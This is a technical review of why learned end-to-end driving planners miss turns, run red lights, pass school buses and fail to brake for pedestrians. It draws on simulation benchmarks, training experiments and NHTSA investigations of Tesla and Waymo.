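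Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers rotated the car by four degrees at the junction entry on turns that a planner normally passed. Garage then failed 3 of 17 turns, the research group's own planner failed 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44. Moving the car five centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. In the second experiment, they reran 71 failed turns and rotated each new plan to cancel the car's heading error, usually by less than two degrees. The planners then passed 36 of the turns. With rotations of the same size in a random direction, they passed three.

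The correction relies on the recorded human path, which no planner has on the road, so it can diagnose the problem but not fix it. It also doesn't explain why the planners correct their heading too little. Rotation towards the inside of the turn caused the failures of garage and the group's own planner, while rotation towards the outside caused those of WA-JEPA. Gao and colleagues found little support for several other explanations, including late turn commands, infrequent replanning and flaws in the rendered images, but they could not rule out that some cars entered the junction too fast.

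Missed turns had another cause, at least in WA-JEPA and DrivoR. Both planners receive a command to go left, right or straight on, but they often drove straight where the road allowed it. At T-junctions, switching WA-JEPA's command from left to right changed the direction of its plan by less than one degree. In its training data, the images and the car's earlier motion usually showed which way the car would turn, so WA-JEPA could learn to plan most turns without using the command.

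DrivoR responded to the command mainly at the low speeds at which human drivers enter turns. When the researchers gave it a false speed reading of two metres a second on 110 turns it had missed, it took 63 and drove past 33.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether training could improve the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The original model passed 19 percent of the AlpaSim turns, and training on human drives raised this to 51 percent. They then let the planner drive in AlpaSim and trained it on the positions it reached, each labelled with a path back to the correct lane, a method called dataset aggregation (DAgger). They also added a rule-based speed controller at this stage, and the pass rate rose to 76 percent. The final planner also passed 56 percent of turns on Odyssey, up from 11 percent, and 47 percent on HUGSIM, up from 3 percent.

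When trained without the labelled samples from its own driving, the planner scored 9 to 15 percentage points lower on the three simulators. Removing the speed controller made no clear difference to the turns. The researchers then deliberately pushed the car off its line and trained the planner to recover. It recovered from such pushes in 23 of 27 test turns, against 14 for a planner trained equally long without them. But it became no better at undisturbed turns, so training on these imposed errors helped less than training on its own.

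### Work zones and pedestrians

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests two planners on 100 routes built in CARLA around roadworks, which change where a car may drive, and pedestrians who step into the road where no sign or signal warns of them. Both planners, LEAD and SimLingo, score well on Bench2Drive. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, while SimLingo uses only a camera.

The 75 work-zone routes follow layouts from a US state's road guidelines, with barrels marking lane changes, merges, exits and detours. In the ten jaywalking routes, a child or adult runs out in front of the car, or a pedestrian stands at a junction. In the other 15 routes, an obstacle such as a bus, a construction vehicle or a building at a corner hides a person from view.

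| Routes | LEAD: successful | LEAD: with a collision | SimLingo: successful | SimLingo: with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones (75) | 35% | 36% | 40% | 45% |
| Jaywalking (10) | 40% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Hidden pedestrians and other road users (15) | 47% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| All (100) | 37% | 43% | 48% | 45% |

On Bench2Drive, LEAD succeeded on 82.1 percent of routes and SimLingo on 67.3 percent. Both did much worse on the routes tested by Sahu and colleagues, where SimLingo did better than LEAD. Its advantage was clearest on the 25 routes with pedestrians or hidden road users, where it succeeded on 18 and LEAD on 11, a difference of only seven routes. Sahu and colleagues did not test a human or a rule-following program on their routes, so it is unclear how many a competent driver would complete.

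In addition to the collisions, LEAD became blocked on 33 of the 100 routes and SimLingo on 19. A planner that cannot find its way through a work zone may hit the barrels, or it may be too cautious and remain stopped.

Sahu and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, the SafeDriving Score. It halves a route's score for contact with a work-zone object and deducts more for a collision without prior braking or for drifting from the lane centre. LEAD scored 11.85 out of 100 and SimLingo 15.27. The scores are this low mainly because the driving was uncomfortable, and the final step multiplies the result by a measure of smoothness. Before that step, LEAD had 36.9 points and SimLingo 37.6, not far below their ordinary driving scores of about 40.

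A planner may have very little time to react. In one scenario, a child ran across the road on a stormy night. LEAD's car braked, accelerated again and hit the child at about 21 kilometres an hour, 1.2 seconds after the child came into view. SimLingo's car hit the child after 0.65 seconds, at about 36 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a car travels about 6.5 metres in that time, which is barely enough to stop on a dry road even with instant full braking. SimLingo's car could have hit the child at a lower speed, but it would probably have had to approach more slowly to avoid the crash.

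Neither planner necessarily broke a traffic rule here, since the child was not at a crossing. Planners in other tests have shown related failures, not yielding to pedestrians in a study based on the UK Highway Code and having trouble at blocked roads in the Fail2Drive benchmark.

### Red lights and lane changes in simulation

Photorealistic simulators offer few chances to test traffic lights. HUGSIM does not record their state, and AlpaSim maps them in only 10 of its 433 scenes. Gao and colleagues therefore counted red-light violations only on Odyssey, with one run per planner. The planners ran between 32 percent (Garage, 18 of 57) and 59 percent (AutoVLA, 32 of 54) of the red lights they met. The group's own planner ran 27 of 64. Alpamayo 1.5 was not included in the count.

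These rates are much worse than the near-perfect traffic-light scores on NAVSIM, partly because the two tests count different things. NAVSIM's percentage covers all scenes, including those without a red light, whereas Gao and colleagues counted only the red lights that a planner met during a longer drive. DrivoR was among the planners they tested, so a planner can score near-perfectly on NAVSIM and still run about a third of red lights or more.

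The Odyssey figures are rough, since each comes from a single run with several dozen lights. Gao and colleagues also give no matching count for the human drivers. Odyssey uses recordings from nuPlan, whose traffic-light labels Dauner and colleagues found unreliable. If Odyssey uses those labels, some of the violations may be labelling errors, but the rates are so high that only a great many errors would bring them down to an acceptable level.

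The planners also had trouble getting into the correct lane before a junction. DrivoR made the necessary lane change cleanly in 2 of 32 cases, and garage, the best of the planners counted, did so in 7 of 19.

In Safe2Drive, LEAD ran a red light on three of 100 routes and SimLingo on six. All three of LEAD's violations and four of SimLingo's happened in clear daytime conditions. SimLingo's other two happened on stormy nights, and none happened in fog. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the planners had trouble determining what a visible signal required, since poor visibility could not explain most of the violations.

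That is possible, but nine violations are very few. Each weather condition was also tested on different routes, about a third of the 100. The daytime routes may have had more red lights, or the cars may have got further along them. The result does show that both planners can run a red light in good visibility.

### Tesla's driver-assistance system

The largest official investigation of such violations on public roads also involves red lights. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, NHTSA (2025), opened it on October 7, 2025, to examine Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The driver remains responsible for obeying the law. The investigation covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles.

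NHTSA started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed none. The agency divided the reported violations into three main kinds.

| Reported violation | Drivers' complaints | Crash reports filed under a federal order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, or a related signal failure | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
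| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

*Some complaints allege more than one violation, so the rows overlap.*

In all six red-light crash reports, the car entered the junction on red and collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car stopped completely, then moved off while the light was still red. Several of the incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since taken action there.

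The reports do not show why the cars moved off. FSD may have misread the light, identified it correctly but planned badly, or relied on wrong map data. In a December 3, 2025 letter, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for information that could distinguish these possibilities. For each crash, it requested a timeline showing how FSD had classified the signals and signs, whether the classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports and 4 media reports.

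The letter also asked how many miles Tesla cars had driven each month with FSD engaged. Calculating a violation rate from the reports requires that figure. The reports may also omit many violations, because drivers choose whether to complain, and a supervising driver can brake before the car enters the junction.

The reports also don't include a comparable rate for human drivers. Tesla has said that FSD is far safer than human driving, but Senator Markey's office, citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading in a letter (2026). Even a sound comparison of crashes would not show whether FSD runs more red lights than people do, since most violations cause no crash.

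NHTSA gave Tesla five more weeks to respond in the traffic-violation investigation, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, a news report carried by LexisNexis. The latest report on the investigation's status, by Electrek in about March 2026, lists it as one of three open NHTSA investigations into FSD. A separate investigation, into FSD's ability to cope with reduced visibility, is further along. NHTSA upgraded it from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, with nine crashes on record, one of them fatal.

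Tesla has said that a single end-to-end neural network trained on video handles FSD's city driving in version 12, released to customers in 2024, and later versions. But the investigation covers every version, including older ones that relied more on hand-written code. The published totals do not show how many incidents involved the newer design.

On July 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 in New Jersey ran a stop sign and hit another car, killing the other car's 82-year-old driver (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). Tesla's report to NHTSA confirms that driver assistance was engaged but does not establish whether it was FSD or the simpler Autopilot, so the crash cannot be counted as a failure of a learned end-to-end planner.

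Tesla also operates robotaxis, and NHTSA has received a petition alleging that they speed in school zones. When the agency opened the file on October 9, 2026, it covered an estimated 1,000 vehicles and contained four reports and no crashes (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) gives a deadline of about January 21, 2027, for that decision.

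### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly passed such buses. The first investigation began in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing.

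Schools in Austin later recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected vehicles on November 17, 2025. It filed a formal recall on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

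Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, says the defect could make a car pass a school bus after initially slowing or stopping. Some of the red-light incidents with FSD also began with a full stop, but this similarity does not imply a common cause. The public record does not establish whether a car slowed because it had recognised a school bus or only because a large vehicle was standing in the road.

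The violations continued after the update. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

Violations continued after the fix, but these facts do not show whether it made them rarer. Most of the incidents came after November 17, but that period was much longer than the few weeks between the start of the first investigation and the fix, and schools and regulators were by then looking for violations. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is not public. Calculating a rate would also require the number of stopped school buses that Waymo cars met before and after the update, and a fair comparison with human drivers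 would require the same count for them. Waymo's citation figure cannot replace these numbers, because a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited and the period since March includes the summer holidays.

In December 2025, Waymo described a system in which learned models predict the behaviour of other road users and generate the car's trajectories, which a further step validates. The system is therefore at least partly learned, but it is not a bare end-to-end planner like those tested in academic benchmarks. A school-bus violation could arise in perception, the learned trajectories, the validation step or the rules around them. NHTSA has opened a query but has not yet determined which.

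## What learning from human driving leaves out

Imitating recorded driving could cause failures for two reasons. The usual training procedure measures how far the planned path is from the recorded one and includes no traffic rules. The recordings also contain few moments when a driver has to react sharply to a signal or hazard.

### The imitation loss

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. A simple imitation loss is the mean squared distance between planned and recorded positions:

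L = (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖²

T is the number of positions in the plan, p̂ₜ is the planned position at step t, and pₜ is the recorded driver's position at that step. Training adjusts the network to lower the average of L over all recorded scenes.

If a plan has ten positions and matches the recording except at the last one, which is a metre too far along the road, the loss is 0.1 square metres. On an open road, this error is harmless. If the recorded driver stopped at a red light with the front bumper at the stop line, the same error puts the car a metre over the line, but the loss is still 0.1. A plan that stops two metres short of the line is legal but has a higher loss, 0.4. If the recorded driver rolled over the line, repeating the violation has a lower loss than stopping legally.

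Other imitation losses have the same gap. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026), a small single-author experiment, uses a loss that compares throttle, brake and steering instead of positions. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) started from a planner whose loss also compares ranges of acceleration and heading. Neither loss has a term for a stop line or the colour of a light. A planner can still learn to stop at red lights because the recorded drivers did, but it has to infer the rule from many pairs of images and paths.

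*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, points out that a recording also shows only one outcome, even where several would have been acceptable. Suppose that at an amber light, half of drivers stop after 20 metres and half continue for 60 metres. If a planner outputs one trajectory and cannot distinguish the two groups, it minimises squared loss by ending the plan at the average, 40 metres, which may be in the middle of the junction. A planner that generates several trajectories can represent both choices, but it must then pick one.

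### How steady driving outweighs braking

A two-minute recording at ten frames a second has 1,200 frames. If the driver brakes for one red light, the car's motion in the last second before braking doesn't show that it is about to stop, so the planner has to predict the stop from the images. If the mean squared error is 4 square metres in those ten frames and 0.2 in the other 1,190, the ten frames add 40 to the total error and the rest add 238. Eliminating the error in the ten frames would lower the total by 14 percent. Training could achieve the same reduction by cutting the error in the other frames by 17 percent, for instance by making the planner follow the lane more closely.

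These figures assume a moderate error, such as braking slightly late. Failing to respond to the light at all produces a much larger error. If the recorded driver slows steadily from 36 kilometres an hour to a stop in four seconds, a five-second plan that keeps the original speed ends 30 metres past where the driver stopped. Its mean squared error is about 190 square metres, as much as 950 of the ordinary frames combined. So imitation gives the planner a strong incentive to stop at most lights, but a much weaker one to stop behind the line.

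Traffic lights were common in the driving logs that Sudhakar and colleagues used at the chip company Qualcomm. About 41 percent of frames contained one, and 10 percent had a relevant stop line ahead. But hard braking (above 3 m/s²) covered about 1.5 percent of frames, and setting off from rest about 2.8 percent. The planner therefore had few examples of lights in which the driver was about to brake hard or set off.

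Collecting more turns does not automatically fix such an imbalance. Kieto recorded CARLA's autopilot on routes chosen to balance left turns, right turns and driving straight on. Even so, 89.5 percent of the quarter-second training samples showed straight driving, because the car spent most of each 30-second recording approaching or leaving the junction. Only 2.0 percent of the samples contained any braking. The shares would differ for human drivers, but the same problem arises whenever a short manoeuvre is part of a longer recording.

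### What RAP did when signs and pedestrians appeared

A planner with high scores can still respond poorly to unfamiliar scenes. One example is RAP, which added the fewest threats in Sun and colleagues' comparison of three planners. In *RAP*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the planner on camera images and on simplified drawings of recorded scenes, with boxes for road users and lines for the road. Its PDMS was 93.8, close to the human drivers' score.

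The evidence on RAP's reactions comes from a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. *Team* (2026) lists two master's students in computer vision, Karthik Pullalarevu and Nikita Malik, and four advisers. They published their findings on a project website, which gives far less detail than a research paper normally does.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Method*, the students used Google's Gemini model to add jaywalking pedestrians to front-camera images from 48 nuPlan scenes. This produced 144 edited scenes, each with one pedestrian, two or three, or a larger group. The students ran open-loop tests on these scenes at several speeds and counted a success if RAP's plan stopped before the pedestrian.

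According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Analysis*, RAP planned to stop in 48.6 percent of scenes at 3 metres a second (11 kilometres an hour), although the car could physically have stopped in all of them. At 7.5 metres a second, it planned to stop in 7.6 percent. RAP takes the car's acceleration as an input. When the students set this to −2 m/s², as if the car were already braking, the share at the lower speed rose to 96.5 percent.

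The students concluded that RAP could plan a stop but had not learned to do so from images alone. They blamed the training data, because no car in the 103,173 nuPlan scenes they examined braked harder than 4.84 m/s². Full braking on a dry road can reach about 8 m/s².

However, the lack of hard stops cannot explain the failures at 3 metres a second. At that speed, gentle braking at 2 m/s², well within the recorded range, stops a car in 2.25 metres. A more plausible cause is that the training data contains too few similar situations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Problem Statement*, jaywalkers and unguarded obstacles appear in fewer than 0.01 percent of training samples. At that rate, they would appear in at most about ten of the 103,173 scenes.

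The result with the changed braking input is also inconclusive. A car that keeps braking at 2 m/s² from that speed stops in 1.5 seconds whether or not anyone is in the road, so RAP may have just continued the motion it was given. The students report no test with the same input but without a pedestrian. The result is therefore also consistent with RAP relying heavily on the car's own motion, which is a separate proposed cause.

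The 103,173 scenes also don't match the training set that Feng and colleagues describe, which had 85,000 samples with both images and drawings and about 480,000 with drawings alone. They also trained part of RAP to rank its plans using the PDMS, so RAP did not learn only by imitation.

Traffic signs affected RAP's plans even less than pedestrians did. The students added stop signs, speed limits and school-zone signs to the images and measured how far each plan moved. The change was close to zero, and no larger than when they added an object that was not a traffic sign. RAP's image encoder did produce different features with and without a sign, so the students concluded that the encoder registered signs but the planning part did not use them.

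Any added object can change image features, so the difference does not show that the encoder could tell a stop sign from an advertisement. The drawings may also be part of the problem, because they include coloured traffic lights but no ordinary traffic signs. Training makes the features of a camera image more like those of the matching drawing, which could teach RAP to discard information about signs, even if the human drivers in the recordings had obeyed them. Some of the missing reactions may have been correct, since a car travelling at 11 kilometres an hour already obeys almost any speed limit.

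The image edits add further uncertainty. An inserted pedestrian may look unnatural, and the students describe editing only the front camera's images, so the other views could have contradicted the front one. But larger obstacles did change RAP's plans at low speeds, so the edits were good enough to affect the planner in some cases.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six other planners more carefully in *ReactBench-AD*. They placed 3D models of pedestrians and cars on the path the human driver had taken, and drew them consistently in every camera view and earlier frame that a planner used. An ordinary object detector found the objects in 99.3 percent of the edited front-camera images.

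The planners still reacted weakly when a standing pedestrian appeared two seconds ahead in NAVSIM scenes. Seeing the pedestrian raised the share of safe plans by only 1.0 percentage point for AutoVLA and 0.4 points for ReCogDrive, another vision-language planner.

The researchers then briefly fine-tuned ReCogDrive on edited scenes, changing only the part that generates trajectories. It learned to brake hard, even in unedited real scenes and for types of object that were not in this training, with almost no loss in ordinary driving. This is stronger evidence than the RAP project's that missing supervision is a cause, because ReCogDrive's vision component stayed the same and so must already have provided enough information to brake.

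### Giving braking and lights more weight

Developers can give correct behaviour more weight in training when it is rare in the recordings. Sudhakar and colleagues tested this with RedLight-VLA, a vision-language planner that uses a front camera and plans five seconds ahead.

Every training sample starts with a weight of 1. The weight rises if the recorded driver is about to brake hard, brake for at least half a second, slow down substantially, set off from rest or speed up sharply. Rarer events get larger weights, up to a limit of 15. In the two-minute example, giving the ten frames before braking a weight of 15 would raise their share of the total error from 14 to 72 percent. The training software then rescales the weights to average 1 so that the larger weights don't make every training step larger.

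The researchers also added training targets for traffic lights and stop lines. Besides its trajectory, the planner had to predict whether a relevant light was present, whether it was red or green, and the distance and angle of any stop line. Existing perception software generated these labels, so nobody had to label the images by hand, but the software's mistakes carried over into training.

| Measure | Original planner | With added targets | With added targets and reweighting |
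|---|---|---|---|
| Plan crosses the line at red while the human stays behind it | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Plan almost stops at green while the human continues | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Speed error at the stop line | 0.816 m/s | 0.773 m/s | 0.712 m/s |
| Average displacement error over 3 seconds, with a light or stop line | 0.274 m | 0.255 m | 0.247 m |
| Average displacement error over 3 seconds, other scenes | 0.268 m | 0.252 m | 0.241 m |

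With both changes, red-light overshoot fell by half a percentage point, a relative drop of about 7 percent. False stops at green rose by 0.7 points, or about 22 percent. The test was open-loop. The researchers give no uncertainty ranges, so chance may explain part of these small differences. Displacement error fell about as much in scenes without lights, which suggests that much of the benefit was a general improvement in copying human paths.

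The trade-off suggests that the planner became more likely to stop, but not necessarily better at recognizing when it should. A planner that stops more often in all conditions will run fewer red lights but make more false stops at green, whereas one that recognizes more accurately when to stop would do less of both. The smaller speed error at the stop line does show some gain in precision.

The planner's predictions of the light's colour matched the perception software's output in about 94 percent of cases. The network therefore contained information about the colour, but the trajectory may not have depended on it.

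False stops were most common with the added targets alone, so extra weight on braking cannot be their only cause. The researchers did not measure how reweighting alone affected overshoot or false stops. They suggest giving extra weight to setting off at green.

It is also hard to say whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The two rates come from different sets of frames, so we cannot simply add them. A plan that ends a few centimetres over the line counts the same as one that continues into cross traffic, and a needless stop at green could cause anything from a short delay to a rear-end collision.

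### Adding the missing examples

Reweighting cannot help with a situation that never occurs in the recordings. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) created such situations by adding road users and signs to reconstructions of real streets. A rule-following program demonstrated the correct driving in these scenes. After each round of training, the researchers tested the planner again and created more examples of the conditions in which it still failed.

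The improvements at stop signs were much larger than RedLight-VLA's at red lights. After four rounds, AutoVLA's rate of stopping within five metres before the line rose from 10.0 to 89.7 percent, and ReCogDrive's rose from zero to 66.7 percent. Unnecessary braking where the sign applied to another road fell from 6.4 to 3.6 percent for AutoVLA and stayed at zero for ReCogDrive, so neither planner had learned to stop everywhere. The test scenes used different streets from the training scenes, but the same method produced both, which probably made the task easier than on a real road.

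In tests where a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle, the share without a planned collision rose from 26.1 to 57.9 percent for AutoVLA and from 39.0 to 76.5 percent for ReCogDrive. Most of the gain came from slowing down before the parked vehicle, as the program had done in every example. Extra braking after the pedestrian appeared remained rare, rising from 9.0 to 11.5 percent for AutoVLA and from 4.5 to 18.5 percent for ReCogDrive on the researchers' measure. The planners had mainly learned to approach parked vehicles carefully, which is useful but does not replace an emergency response.

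Each training scene with a pedestrian had a matching scene without one. When ReCogDrive was trained without the pedestrian-free scenes, its collision-free rate rose from 75.1 to 94.4 percent, but its score for forward progress on an empty road fell from 0.669 to 0.224 because it braked indiscriminately. The training data therefore needs examples of when to continue as well as when to stop.

A planner can produce better individual plans and still drive worse. In closed-loop simulation, AutoVLA's collision rate with pedestrians rose from 35.6 to 74.9 percent after open-loop training, perhaps because its errors accumulated. Further training in closed loop reduced the rate to 12.3 percent.

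### Whether more human driving would close the gap

A large enough set of recordings might contain enough red lights, stop signs and sudden hazards to make special treatment of them unnecessary. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of scale in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, using up to 4 million driving samples, or about 30,000 hours.

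Displacement error fell steadily, in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, so doubling the data lowers the error by about 12 percent and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. In closed-loop tests, however, scores for obeying rules rose unevenly, and safety improved more slowly once the planner had a few hundred thousand samples.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the unstable rule scores to an imitation loss that includes no rules. Their planner received the traffic light's state as a direct input, so trouble recognising the light's colour in the images cannot fully explain the result. The closed-loop test used only 100 reconstructed scenes, which did not match the 1,300 in the open-loop test, so the choice of scenes could explain part of the difference.

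Choosing the right data was more efficient. The researchers increased the share of two rare kinds of manoeuvre between main roads and side roads in the training set without changing its total size. Doubling the number of examples reduced displacement error on those manoeuvres by 9.7 to 16.9 percent, and quadrupling it reduced the error by 22.8 to 32.9 percent. This required only hundreds or thousands of extra samples of these manoeuvres. Lower displacement error does not show that the planner broke fewer rules, however.

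More data can therefore help with behaviour that human drivers sometimes show, such as braking late for a light. It helps less with situations that careful drivers avoid, such as drifting off the road and having to recover. Sudhakar and colleagues write that "a behavior missing from the logs cannot be produced", which is too strict if it means that every situation must appear in the recordings. Zheng and colleagues found that planners trained on more data could combine familiar elements in new scenes. ReCogDrive learned to brake for unfamiliar objects, but only after training on examples of hard braking for other objects.

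Planners can also learn from driving that no human did. *DriveZero*, from Xiaomi, used reinforcement learning to train a program that was given the true positions of all road users in simulated scenes based on nuPlan recordings. A camera-based planner then learned from that program's trajectories instead of human ones. It reached a PDMS of 95.3, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8, which shows that a planner can score well without imitating human trajectories. But because the PDMS ignores traffic lights and stop signs, the result does not show that the planner obeys them better than the human drivers did.

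## Why a planner can detect a hazard and still not brake

Some planners drive into obstacles that their own image features reveal. One likely cause is that they rely too heavily on the car's own motion. Recent speed predicts the next few seconds of recorded driving so well that a planner trained by imitation can reach a low error while making little use of its cameras.

### How past motion becomes a shortcut

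Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 10 metres a second. A plan that holds this speed for three seconds ends 30 metres ahead, and in most recordings the driver ended up near that point. Past motion also helps to predict much of the braking. If a driver brakes for three seconds, a recording at ten frames a second has 30 frames of braking, and the car is already slowing down in nearly all of them, so a planner can match the driver in those frames by continuing the deceleration. It needs the cameras most just before braking begins, when the car's motion doesn't yet predict it.

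On the road, the recent motion is the planner's own, not that of a human who has already reacted to the hazard. If the planner has not begun to brake, its history shows steady driving, which usually continued in the training data.

A planner can detect a hazard and still not brake because of causal confusion, in which a network learns to rely on something that accompanied the expert's action but did not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a camera view that includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian in the road. Its training error is low, but on the road it fails to brake because the light comes on only after braking has started.

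They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two otherwise identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's past path. That network predicted held-out expert driving better but drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions and 2.94 interventions, compared with 3.38 and 1.30 for the other network. The collision counts varied widely, but driving worse despite predicting better is typical of causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls causal confusion the copycat problem when the misleading cue is the previous action.

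The same cue can also keep a car from moving. Codevilla, López and colleagues found this in CARLA and named it the inertia problem (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). A car waiting at a red light stays still in almost every recorded frame, so the network learns to associate low speed with not accelerating and has trouble setting off again. To counter this, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to pick up cues such as free road and traffic lights.

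Newer planners can still have this problem. *DriveMA* (2026) shows three scenes in which RAP planned almost no movement for the stationary car although the light was green. These selected examples do not show how often this happens.

### Planners without cameras

AD-MLP, the camera-free network mentioned earlier, showed how well a planner could score on nuScenes by using the shortcut. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave it 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its average displacement error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, a leading planner with cameras. Its collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19 percent against 0.14, a difference of only two or three samples out of 4,819.

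The command contained part of the answer, because the researchers derived it from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. Without the command, the error was 0.35 metres, still lower than VAD's.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) kept the command but removed the past positions, and their network also had an error of 0.35 metres. They then changed the inputs to VAD itself.

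| Input to VAD | Average displacement error | Plans with a collision | Plans that cross the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

Blank images raised VAD's planning error by nine centimetres, while a false speed reading raised it by almost three metres. The comparison exaggerates VAD's reliance on speed, because any planner needs to know how fast the car is going. If the car is travelling at 10 metres a second and the planner receives a reading of 5, a plan to hold a steady speed ends 15 metres short after three seconds.

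When VAD was given blank images instead of camera input, its plans crossed the road's edge 50% more often, but its displacement error barely changed. Most of nuScenes is straight driving, where a planner can often match the human path without camera input.

Displacement error can also fail to show that a planner relies on irrelevant objects. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined SparseDrive, a planner that keeps an internal list of the road users it detects. The study removed road users from this list one at a time and measured how far the plan moved. It used a hand-written formula based on position, movement and type to judge which road users could physically affect the car.

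Relevant road users moved the plan 9.5 times as far as irrelevant ones on average, but in some frames an irrelevant road user moved it just as far as a relevant one. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant road users, the nuScenes displacement figures changed by less than 0.1 metres.

### How testing changed

Planners gain less from the shortcut on later benchmarks. Dauner and colleagues filtered out the easiest scenes for NAVSIM. On the remaining scenes, a small network with the car's speed, acceleration and route command but no sensors scored 65.6 on PDMS, NAVSIM's driving score. Four planners with sensors scored between 83.4 and 84.0. One of them, TransFuser, still scored 81.8 without its speed and acceleration inputs, so it was planning mostly from its sensors.

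Closed-loop tests penalise the shortcut more heavily. *iPad* (2025) lists a driving score of only 18.05 for AD-MLP on Bench2Drive.

These tests expose a planner that depends entirely on past motion, but a planner can also use its cameras in ordinary scenes and still rely too heavily on past motion when it should brake. *PixelPilot* (2026) reports that two vision-language planners, OmniDrive and Impromptu-VLA, had much lower displacement errors with the ego state alone than with images alone. The paper's own planner had a lower error with images alone (0.71 metres) than with the ego state alone (0.90 metres), so the imbalance is not inevitable.

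Removing the ego state helps some planners but hurts others. *DriveMLP* (2026) tested planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. Adding the ego state lowered the score of an imitation-trained transformer from 61.3 to 54.8, but raised the score of a planner trained by closed-loop reinforcement learning from 78.8 to 90.4. The second planner was trained on the results of its own driving, so it may have learned when past motion was a poor guide.

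General vision-language models, on which many planners build, also tend to follow a supplied speed. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) gave such models nuScenes video and asked how fast the car should be going three seconds later. Even the best model's average error was 6.5 kilometres an hour larger than the error from repeating the current speed. When the prompt contained a false current speed, the models often followed it over the evidence in the video. The study included models related to those inside Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA, but mostly tested models before any training for driving.

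### Three possible reasons for a missed stop

None of these experiments shows whether a planner that failed to brake had detected the hazard. In an October 2026 study of Alpamayo 1.5, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, divided the problem into three questions:

- **Is the hazard represented?** Can a simple program tell from the planner's image features whether an obstacle is in the way?
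- **Can the trajectory generator produce a stop?** Alpamayo's generative head might be unable to form a plan with enough braking.
- **Does the hazard influence the plan?** If the obstacle appears and everything else stays the same, does the plan change enough to avoid it?

If the answers are yes, yes and no, Cercola and colleagues call the failure a perception-action binding gap. Better detection would then help little, because the link from the detected obstacle to the planned speed is missing. In the student project on RAP, added signs changed the planner's image features but not its plans, which suggests a similar gap.

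### What Alpamayo 1.5 did in front of an obstacle

Cercola and colleagues built pairs of scenes in CARLA with the same location, camera positions and past motion of the car. Only one scene in each pair had a stationary obstacle in the lane, between 8 and 30 metres ahead. Obstacles appeared in 144 scenes at six sites and in another 91 at six new sites. The planner generated six trajectories for each scene. The researchers counted a plan as a failure if the car would sweep over any part of the obstacle's footprint.

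At the first six sites, 58.1 percent of plans entered the footprint. At the new sites, 65.0 percent did.

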